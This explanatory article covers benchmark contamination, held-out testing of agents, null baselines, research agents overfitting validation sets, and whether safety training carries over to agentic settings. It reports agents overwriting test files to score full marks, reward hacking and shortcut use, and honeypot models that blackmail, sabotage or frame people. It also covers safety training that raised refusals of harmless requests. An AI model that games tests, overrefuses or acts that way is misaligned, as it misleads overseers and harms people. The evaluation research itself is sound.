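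Qin and colleagues counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, with none of this text in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. They then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
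|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with no credit for leaked items | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

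Baidu's ERNIE fell from first place to last, Hy3 rose from third to first, and MiMo fell from second to third. Anyone who had chosen a base model by its average score would have picked ERNIE, whose score depended most on leaked questions.

#### How to read the adjusted scores

Giving leaked items no credit is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. Under this rule, ERNIE's score on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, fell from 100% to 3.66%. ERNIE had recited all but six of the problems and solved those six, so the adjusted score isn't evidence that it can't program.

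The published figures also allow a more generous estimate, the accuracy on items that did not leak. For GSM8K, ERNIE's adjusted score is 17.21% and 19.9% of the items did not leak, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with 91% on the full test. This estimate may be too high, since the model could have memorised items without reciting them. Its real ability could lie anywhere between the adjusted score and this estimate, and only a fresh test can narrow the range.

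The audit misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with many more tests, yet the audit counted only 6.1% of it as leaked for ERNIE, probably because small differences in wording or in the reference solutions prevented exact matches. ERNIE therefore kept nearly all its credit for problems it could recite in another version. None of the four models recited anything from MATH-500, but Qin and colleagues warn that a zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean. Their method may work best when a model saw the test as one continuous file.

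It also produces some false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model can write the second sentence after seeing the first. All four models matched 12.6–14.4% of it, including the two with few matches elsewhere. Their similar rates suggest that WinoGrande's structure causes these matches.

Four base models can't establish the title's claim that contamination is accelerating, particularly when two of them look fairly clean. Qin and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing successive models. They gave 63 computer tasks with hidden grading tests to Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to an automatic judge, the newer model stated rules found only in the hidden tests on nine of the tasks, while the older model did so on one. This is worrying, but both models come from one developer.

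### Remedies and what each leaves open

Since nobody can inspect most training data, test designers try to make items that the data can't contain, or that it covers poorly.

| Remedy | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A private twin of a public test | The model memorised these items | Whether the twin is equally difficult, and whether it stays private |
| Questions written after a date | The model trained on these items | Whether the questions resemble older ones |
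| Generated variants | The model met the same version | Whether the changes made the task harder |
| An unfamiliar format | The model had much practice in this format | Whether the format is hard for any learner |
| A split by closeness to pretraining | Well-learned items hide failures on the rest | Whether the remaining items are unfamiliar or just difficult |

#### Private and dated questions

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the style of the school mathematics test GSM8K, and compared language models' scores on the two sets (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models did up to 8% worse on the new set.

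The gap between a model's scores on the public questions and on their private twin measures dependence on the public questions only if the two sets are equally difficult. A small gap doesn't establish broad generalisation either, because the twin's questions are in the same style as the thousands of GSM8K-style problems a model may have been trained on. The twin is also hard to keep private, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions to that developer.

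Testers can use public questions if they were published after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, regularly adds new problems for this purpose. The drop from 20% on AIME 2024 to 0% on AIME 2025 in the completion test shows how well a date can separate memorised problems from new ones. But the tester has to know when training ended, including any later updates, and the questions are no longer new to any model that has trained on them. An author may also have adapted a new question from an old one, so a recent date doesn't guarantee that the question is unlike anything in the training data.

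#### Generated variants

A problem generator can produce a new test whenever the old one leaks. But it works best for problems with a simple formal structure, and success at random arithmetic is weak evidence of skill at competition mathematics. If the generator is public, a developer can also train on unlimited examples from it. The exact test items would still be new, but they would come from the same distribution as the training data.

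Changing existing problems keeps the tests closer to real work. MaxxBench (2026) alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to the originals. The altered tasks could also be harder. To measure how much harder, researchers could test a model known to have trained on neither version, then subtract its drop in score from the other models' drops.

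#### Unfamiliar formats

EsoLang-Bench tests models on 80 ordinary programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in five obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. These languages have almost no commercial use, so AI developers have little reason to train models on them.

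To solve a problem, a program had to pass all six of its tests. The best models of early 2026 solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. All nine were from the easiest quarter of the test. GPT-5.4 had up to five attempts at each problem, with error messages in between. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. Newer models may do better.

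The comparison with Python shows that the models could solve the underlying problems, but it isn't an in-distribution control for the other languages, because they are difficult as well as rare. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and an experienced Python programmer would also struggle with them. Sharma and Chopra say that both rarity and difficulty contribute to the failures, and the errors suggest the same. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs were not valid code, as one would expect if it had seen little of these languages in training. Its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs more often ran but gave wrong results, which could equally reflect the difficulty of expressing an algorithm with so few tools.

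An in-distribution control, trained on a large number of Brainfuck programs, would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

#### Splitting by closeness to pretraining

The last remedy is to keep an existing test but separate the items the model had already learned well in pretraining from the rest. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. The models started from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. They were then trained on some kinds of image, such as sketches, and tested on another kind, such as photographs from wildlife cameras.

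A test image's similarity to the closest image in a large pretraining collection predicted accuracy only weakly. A better predictor was how well the pretrained network matched the image with its correct label before any further training. This match was measured as the cosine similarity between vectors representing the image and a caption such as "a photo of a dog".

They used this score to divide five datasets. They removed images scoring below 0.15 because these often had wrong labels, and images scoring above 0.4 because these often contained written words that gave away the answer. Images scoring from 0.15 to 0.21 became DomainBed-OOP ("out of pretraining"), and the rest became DomainBed-IP ("in pretraining").

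Every training method tested did poorly on DomainBed-OOP, and the newest did no better than older ones. On DomainBed-IP, some methods beat a model that had trained on the target kind of image. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference and made the newer methods appear to generalise better.

However, the difficult group isn't necessarily "out of pretraining", because the score measures how well the network learned an image's label, not whether similar images were in its training data. A blurred photograph of a badger may score low even if the network saw thousands of badgers. The researchers also set the boundary at 0.21 because accuracy began to rise there, which guaranteed some difference between the groups. The comparison between methods within DomainBed-OOP doesn't have this problem and is more informative.

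The split is also specific to one pretrained network. A tester could similarly divide a language benchmark by how well the base model handled each item before fine-tuning. This would help show what fine-tuning added, but it couldn't show whether the base model's own successes came from memory.

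## Agents in unseen tasks and environments

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by clicking through a website or running code. The software around the model, called a harness, passes it information and carries out its actions. Unknown training data is a problem for tests of agents, as it is for tests of language models. A developer can also write knowledge of the test into the harness, so an agent may have the answers even if its model never trained on them. An agent that can do new tasks in a familiar environment may still fail in a new environment, such as a different online shop or simulated house.

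### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) proposed that held-out tasks should differ more from those developers could see when the claim about an agent is broader. It distinguished four levels of generality and checked 17 benchmarks against them.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks with an adequate holdout, mid-2024 |
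|---|---|---|
| It does one task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| It does one task, such as booking flights, even when conditions change | Examples that differ in a likely way, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| It does any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| It works across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The count was generous because benchmarks could pass with only a stated plan to add a holdout. Seven had neither a holdout nor a plan. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which claim the designers intended, so some benchmarks may belong in a different row.

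When a benchmark has no held-out tasks, developers can tailor an agent to the tasks it will be scored on. This happened with WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The web agent STeP had policies written for those particular tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the paper that introduced WebArena and over 10 points ahead of its nearest rival.

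That policy works until the site changes its addresses, and such small risks add up. If a task relies on 20 such policies and a redesign has a 2% chance of breaking each one, the agent will fail about a third of the time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that STeP's developers wanted to combine policies for tasks known in advance, and their design suits that purpose. The 35.8% is good evidence that the approach works on those tasks, but very weak evidence of how it would do on other web tasks, which is what a company choosing an agent from the leaderboard would want to know.

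WebArena's websites are fixed copies, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent copes with a redesign. Live websites do change, but the changes can break the benchmark's tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in the benchmark OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed. The grading code often looked for page elements that had moved or disappeared. The broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points. It is safer to alter a fixed copy deliberately, then run a scripted solution to confirm that the task is still possible and that the grader accepts a correct result.

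### Retrying as a null baseline

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether agents' scores were due to their complex designs. The agents LDB, LATS and Reflexion had high reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They run their code on example tests and, if it fails, debug it, explore alternatives or reflect on the mistake before trying again.

The null baselines keep the repeated attempts but leave out the debugging and reflection. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which makes the output more random. The table gives averages over five runs, all using GPT-4.

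| System | Problems solved | Cost of one run through the test |
|---|---|---|
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |

LDB's lead over warming is about a sixth of one problem. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems than a single call to GPT-4. Extra attempts alone can raise accuracy, so an agent's score needs to be compared with that of a simple program with a similar budget.

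Reflection might still help on harder problems, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. GPT-4 already solved about 90% of these problems in one attempt, which left little room for any design to show an advantage. The null baselines also rely on example tests to decide when to stop, and a real request may not come with any.

### The agent that does nothing

In tau-bench, an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop and can look up and change their records. Some requests are impossible to grant, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader counts such a task as a success if the records stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, this null baseline beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

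An agent's skill score is the share of the distance from the null to the ceiling that it covers. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks, where the null scores 38%, has a skill score of (50 − 38) / (100 − 38) = 0.19. On the retail tasks, where the null scores 6%, the same 50% would give 44/94 = 0.47. The grader checks a few answers only by searching for the right text, so an agent that prints the whole database passes those tasks too. This stronger null scores about 40% on the airline tasks, which lowers the skill score there to 0.17.

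Another option is to drop the tasks that the idle agent passes. This can give a very different score, depending on which tasks the tested agent passed. The table shows three agents that each pass 50 of 100 airline tasks.

| Passed, of the 38 tasks that need no change | Passed, of the other 62 | Skill score | Score after dropping the 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 12 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 19 | 31 | 0.19 | 50% |
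| 0 | 50 | 0.19 | 81% |

The two methods agree only if the agent passes every task that the idle agent passes. A real agent may fail some of them, because it can wrongly change a ticket while trying to help. If the results for individual tasks are available, dropping the 38 gives a better estimate of how often the agent completes a legitimate request.

But dropping them also removes the test of whether the agent turns down forbidden requests, and an airline would care about that. Repairing the tasks would keep the test. The grader could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer which rule prevents the change. An idle agent would then fail, which would make the raw score easier to interpret. A null baseline that refuses every request and cites the most common rule would show whether the repair had worked.

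Similar faults are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or could not pass even with it. In WebArena, an empty reply passed tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything.

An idle agent can't discover a shortcut like the one in SWE-Lancer, so testers also need to read the records of what capable agents did. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 such records from 15 benchmarks. They required evidence that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result, because an agent that opens a hidden file but ignores it has not inflated its score. Where possible, they compared the score with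 one obtained on the same task without the shortcut, and found large inflation. A language model made the initial judgements, so the audit could have missed some shortcuts or mistaken ordinary behaviour for shortcut use, although the researchers checked the model's evidence against the records.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Most evaluations of agents trained by reinforcement learning test them in the environment where they trained. Two 2026 studies trained agents in one environment at a time and also tested them in others.

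#### Small gains elsewhere

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in five text-based environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, where it does household chores; and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

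The first experiment tested a shift in difficulty within each environment, with tasks divided into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The in-distribution control, a model trained on hard tasks, scored 81.4. The shift therefore lowered the WebShop score by only about 4 points, and scores in the other environments by 2 to 10 points.

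Moving to a new environment was much harder. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
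| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training added 41 points in the environment where it took place and 3.4 points elsewhere. About 60% of the gain elsewhere came from BabyAI, where scores improved after training in any of the other environments. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain elsewhere is 1.7 points. The smaller model's average gain elsewhere was 3.3 points, close to the larger model's 3.4.

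Training in BabyAI did the most harm, lowering the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and couldn't choose valid actions without it. The harm doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, because further training in BabyAI also lowered the WebShop score of a model already trained in TextCraft, from 38.3 to 23.0.

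The 3B model doesn't fit this explanation well. It trained with the same list of actions, and neither WebShop nor ALFWorld lists valid actions, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The 7B model's ALFWorld score rose slightly. Dependence on the list may be part of the cause, but it doesn't predict in which environment a model's score will fall.

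Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 82.5 on TextCraft and 86.3 on WebShop, almost unchanged from its WebShop score before the second stage. Xi and colleagues also trained a model in all five environments in turn, and it did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them. These results are useful to a developer, but the final scores don't measure generalisation to a new environment, because by then the model has trained in all five.

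#### Losses elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found a less favourable pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). Because the model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, they first gave it preparatory training. In their main comparison across all four environments, reinforcement learning in one environment lowered the success rate in every other one, by an average of 4.4 points.

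The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the preparatory training had covered WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, so only Sokoban was new to the model. Most of the losses may therefore have occurred because the model forgot recent training, not because it failed to generalise. Xi and colleagues started from models without this preparation, so those models had less to forget. The studies also used different models.

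The preparation involved a trade-off. A second starting model had received only a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop. When it trained further in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0, while the more broadly prepared model's score fell only from 38.3 to 34.0. On Sokoban, which the preparation had not covered, the more broadly prepared model did worse. To measure transfer to a new environment, a tester must therefore exclude that environment from every stage of training, including the preparation.

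### What makes transfer likely

Xi and colleagues emphasise how closely the training and test environments match. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points, apparently because both involve searching. The untrained model often pasted the whole request into the shop's search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. Xi and colleagues also think some environments are easier to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA were hard to transfer to, perhaps because both reject inexact actions and give little feedback; ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

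Liu and colleagues instead emphasise two properties of the training environment, the amount of information in each state and the complexity of the planning. They measured the first by the average number of characters in a state and the second by the average number of steps, counting a failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Trained in | Change there, in points | Average change in the other three | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
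|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both properties, and training in them did the least harm. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Training in a similar environment didn't always prevent harm either. ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar actions, but training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, more than training in either of the other environments did.

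Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish the cause. The environments that did the least harm are also not the ones where the model improved most, so the harm might grow with the amount learned. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained for longer in Sokoban and SciWorld. The Sokoban gain grew to 68.4 points, more than the gain in ALFWorld, but that model still did better in other environments than the one trained in ALFWorld. The amount learned therefore can't explain the whole difference.

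They also tried to increase the information directly, by adding irrelevant details to the states in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue. Scores in other environments rose by a relative 33% for the model trained in WebShop, 7% for the one trained in ALFWorld and 6% for the one trained in Sokoban. Most were still lower than before reinforcement learning.

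This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of four environments, because only the added text changed. But its results only partly fit the proposed explanation. If a lack of information were the main problem, ALFWorld should have gained the most, since its states are about half as long as the others'. WebShop gained far more, although its states were already long. The added details may help mainly by teaching the agent to ignore irrelevant text, rather than by giving it more useful information.

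#### Changing one thing at a time

Environments differ in vocabulary, rules, feedback and available actions all at once. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated some of these differences in a small artificial environment where agents used tools to look up places and do calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either by imitating correct demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, then changed only one aspect of the environment.

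One test replaced the tools' names with random strings, so the agent had to read the descriptions. In another, a tool kept its familiar name but its description now prohibited its use. Agents trained by imitation often relied on the name and called the tool anyway. Agents trained by reinforcement learning made fewer such mistakes and were also better at switching to another tool when told to. Both types did badly when they had to use the tools in the reverse of the order learned in training, and both usually invented an answer when the task was impossible.

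Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the demonstrations, for instance by renaming tools or inserting errors. After this change, prohibiting a tool lowered performance by 4 points, compared with about 50 before. Agents recognised 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. Refusing every task would score 100% on that measure, but the agents' good results on solvable tasks rule out this explanation.

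The improvement on impossible tasks is still weak evidence of generalisation, since the altered demonstrations included unrecoverable errors like those in the test. The reversed tool order is a better test because none of the described alterations reversed the order. On that test, the loss fell from 28 points to about 10, which suggests that varied training can also help with a change it doesn't directly cover.

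### The harness is part of the claim

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules an agent has to work out by acting. People can solve all of them. In an invented example, a model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that uses its developer's own context management features, which control what information stays available to the model as the record of its actions grows.

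The 60% is the score to compare with other models' scores on the standard harness, while the 95% is informative for someone who will use the model with the developer's context management. Neither score measures the model alone, because the standard harness, like the developer's, affects what the model can remember. When the agent fails a puzzle with one harness and solves it with the other, the puzzle may have been within the model's reasoning ability both times.

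The higher score would be misleading if the harness contained knowledge of the puzzles, as STeP's policies did for WebArena. General context management, by contrast, could also help in other long tasks, and testing the same harness on unrelated tasks would show whether it does. To separate the contributions of model and harness, a tester could run several models with each harness, along with a null agent that chooses random actions.

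### When agents optimise against the test

Developers adjust their systems in response to benchmark scores, and agents can now do this themselves. A research agent trains a model, checks the model's score on a validation set, changes the code and tries again. After many attempts, the best score may partly reflect quirks of that validation set.

#### Overfitting to a validation set

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, looked for this with research agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Their eight datasets covered tasks such as recognising images and predicting text. Each dataset had a validation set for the agent's feedback and a separate holdout set that only the researchers used.

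They reasoned that a strategy fitted to the quirks of thousands of validation examples would be hard to describe briefly. So in one experiment, a fresh agent had to reproduce the first agent's result from a very short description, without seeing the validation set or the original code. Descriptions of 32 tokens were largely sufficient. In one language-modelling run, a 16-token description that named choices such as network size and training algorithm was enough. Performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens.

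In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best. It did as well as or better than an agent that saw the actual scores. Feedback this limited also allows a guarantee. If the agent makes at most T attempts, there are at most

N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

possible patterns of feedback up to its j-th improvement. With n validation examples, the difference between validation accuracy and true accuracy is then at most

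√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence for all seven together.

The same study also produced clear overfitting when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description. In the earlier experiments, the software had hidden the validation examples, and the instructions had simply told the agents to try a range of approaches.

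The reassuring results therefore apply to agents that can't read the validation data and aren't told to exploit it. They also concern new examples from the same dataset, the narrowest claim in Kapoor and colleagues' scheme. Several of the datasets are well known, such as the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A short description may work because the model has already learned recipes that people refined on that data over many years, so an unfamiliar dataset would be a harder test.

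#### Separating selection from the final test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested whether improvements carry over to new tasks. In their system, AIDE², one agent repeatedly rewrites the harness of another, while the model inside stays the same. They kept three kinds of score apart:

- The agent sees a public score while it works on a task.
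- A private score on held-out data from the same tasks determines whether to keep a rewrite.
- Four outside benchmarks, which play no part in choosing rewrites, serve as the final test.

In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years. The 0.778 is probably a little too high, because picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. The scores on the four outside benchmarks don't have this bias, and the final agent matched or beat Weco AI's agent on all of them.

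Three of those benchmarks involve the same kinds of work as the selection tasks. Only WeatherBench 2, which the researchers used to test improvements to a weather-forecasting program, was out of distribution in the kind of work involved. The rewritten agents found almost the same improvement in each of three runs, while the original agent and the company's agent each found a comparable one at most once. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task, and the developers did the testing themselves.

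Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without making a real improvement. The rate fell from 55% to 32% on a type of programming task absent from the selection tests. Selecting agents by their private scores evidently didn't increase reward hacking on those tasks, although 32% is still high.

The results also show a possible sign of overfitting. The agent from step 47 did better than the final agent, from step 85, on WeatherBench 2 and on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, but worse on the other two outside benchmarks. The two rewrites accepted after step 47 had raised the private score without consistently helping on new tasks. The difference could also be noise, especially on WeatherBench 2, which had only one task and three runs. If the developers now chose the step-47 agent because of these results, they would be using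 the outside benchmarks for selection and would need new ones for the final test.

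## Safety training tested outside the situations it was trained on

Developers use safety training to stop models from behaving harmfully, for instance by deceiving users or helping with crimes. A model that behaves well afterwards may have lost the harmful behaviour altogether, or only in situations like those in its training. Developers can't tell which has happened using only tests that resemble the training.

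*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic met this problem while trying to improve its Claude models. The tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt an AI agent to pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered this only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit.

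A second dataset contained only conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of it improved the honeypot results about as much as 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the audit. The honeypots are very different from this model's training data, so a low honeypot rate is better evidence of good behaviour in general for this model than for the one trained on lookalikes. The researchers compared many datasets on these honeypots, so the best result probably overstates slightly how well that model behaves.

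### Choosing what to change

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to tell its user when a software test fails, instead of hiding the failure. The developer could then change:

- the scenario, so that the agent finds an error in an accounting report
- the tools, so that hiding the error means editing a spreadsheet or an email
- the goal, so that the agent is trying to win a contract and has a new reason to hide bad news
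- the format, so that a model trained in conversation has to work alone over many steps

A held-out test of safety training should keep the harmful behaviour the same and change the situation around it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) requires a held-out test to use the same mechanism as the tests that guided training, and treats lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms. This makes a failure easier to interpret but limits what a pass shows. If the tests cover lying under pressure, a model that passes has stopped doing so in new situations but may still lie on instruction.

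### From conversation to action

The change of format matters most in practice, because much safety training consists of conversations while many models now act through tools. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025, trained a model in coding environments where it learned to cheat for reward. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training did work, which serves as a rough in-distribution control because it suggests that the agentic tests were not simply too hard for safety training to affect.

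Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested models on 384 harmful requests, each written in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools such as bank transfers or patient records. They counted how often a model refused the chat version but made an unsafe tool call in a matching tool version. The last two columns give this rate for prompts with a neutral system message and for prompts with added safety reminders.

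| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools | Neutral message | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The rules for detecting unsafe calls flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless requests, so false alarms don't explain the gap. The wording might explain part of it, since the tool versions named particular tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this difference by using identical prompts, and also reports many more violations when tools are available.

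Safety training in chat can still reduce harmful tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on plain-text refusals with no tool calls, then tested them on 296 different harmful behaviours. Harmful tool use fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to every model, and each result came from a single training run.

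The content of the conversations seems to matter as much as their format. The ethical-advice data consisted entirely of chat, yet it improved behaviour in agentic honeypots. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, little better than without the training. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system messages to ordinary chat training, honeypot results improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

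### Nulls for safety training

| Null baseline | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The model before safety training | The harmful behaviour was already rare |
| The same model after equal training on unrelated data | Any further training would have helped |
| The same examples with a different reward | The examples made the difference, whatever the reward |
| The untrained model with a plain instruction to behave well | An instruction would have been enough |
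| A model that refuses everything | A useless model can pass |

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. Their main null baseline was a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data. The model trained with the new conversations scored higher than this baseline on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and its average over all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

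Another null model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the main model did on seven, so the conversations alone don't explain the gains. A version trained only on health conversations also beat the null on 17 of 19 evaluations. Its score for resisting reward hacking on impossible coding tasks, which are unrelated to health, rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

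A plain instruction can be a strong null baseline. In the table above, a few sentences of safety reminders in the prompt lowered Gemma's rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3%, so training that lowered it to 10% would have achieved less than the reminders did. The reminders barely helped Mistral, so training that lowered its rate to 10% would be impressive. Training may still be worthwhile when it only matches an instruction, because a user or developer can leave the instruction out.

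A null model that refuses every request would score well on a test of harmful requests, so safety evaluations also need to include harmless ones. Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 29% for the accepted methods.

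Refusals also rose in the OpenAI study, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the questions that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Refusals therefore can't explain all of the overall improvement, though this comparison doesn't show how much of it they produced.

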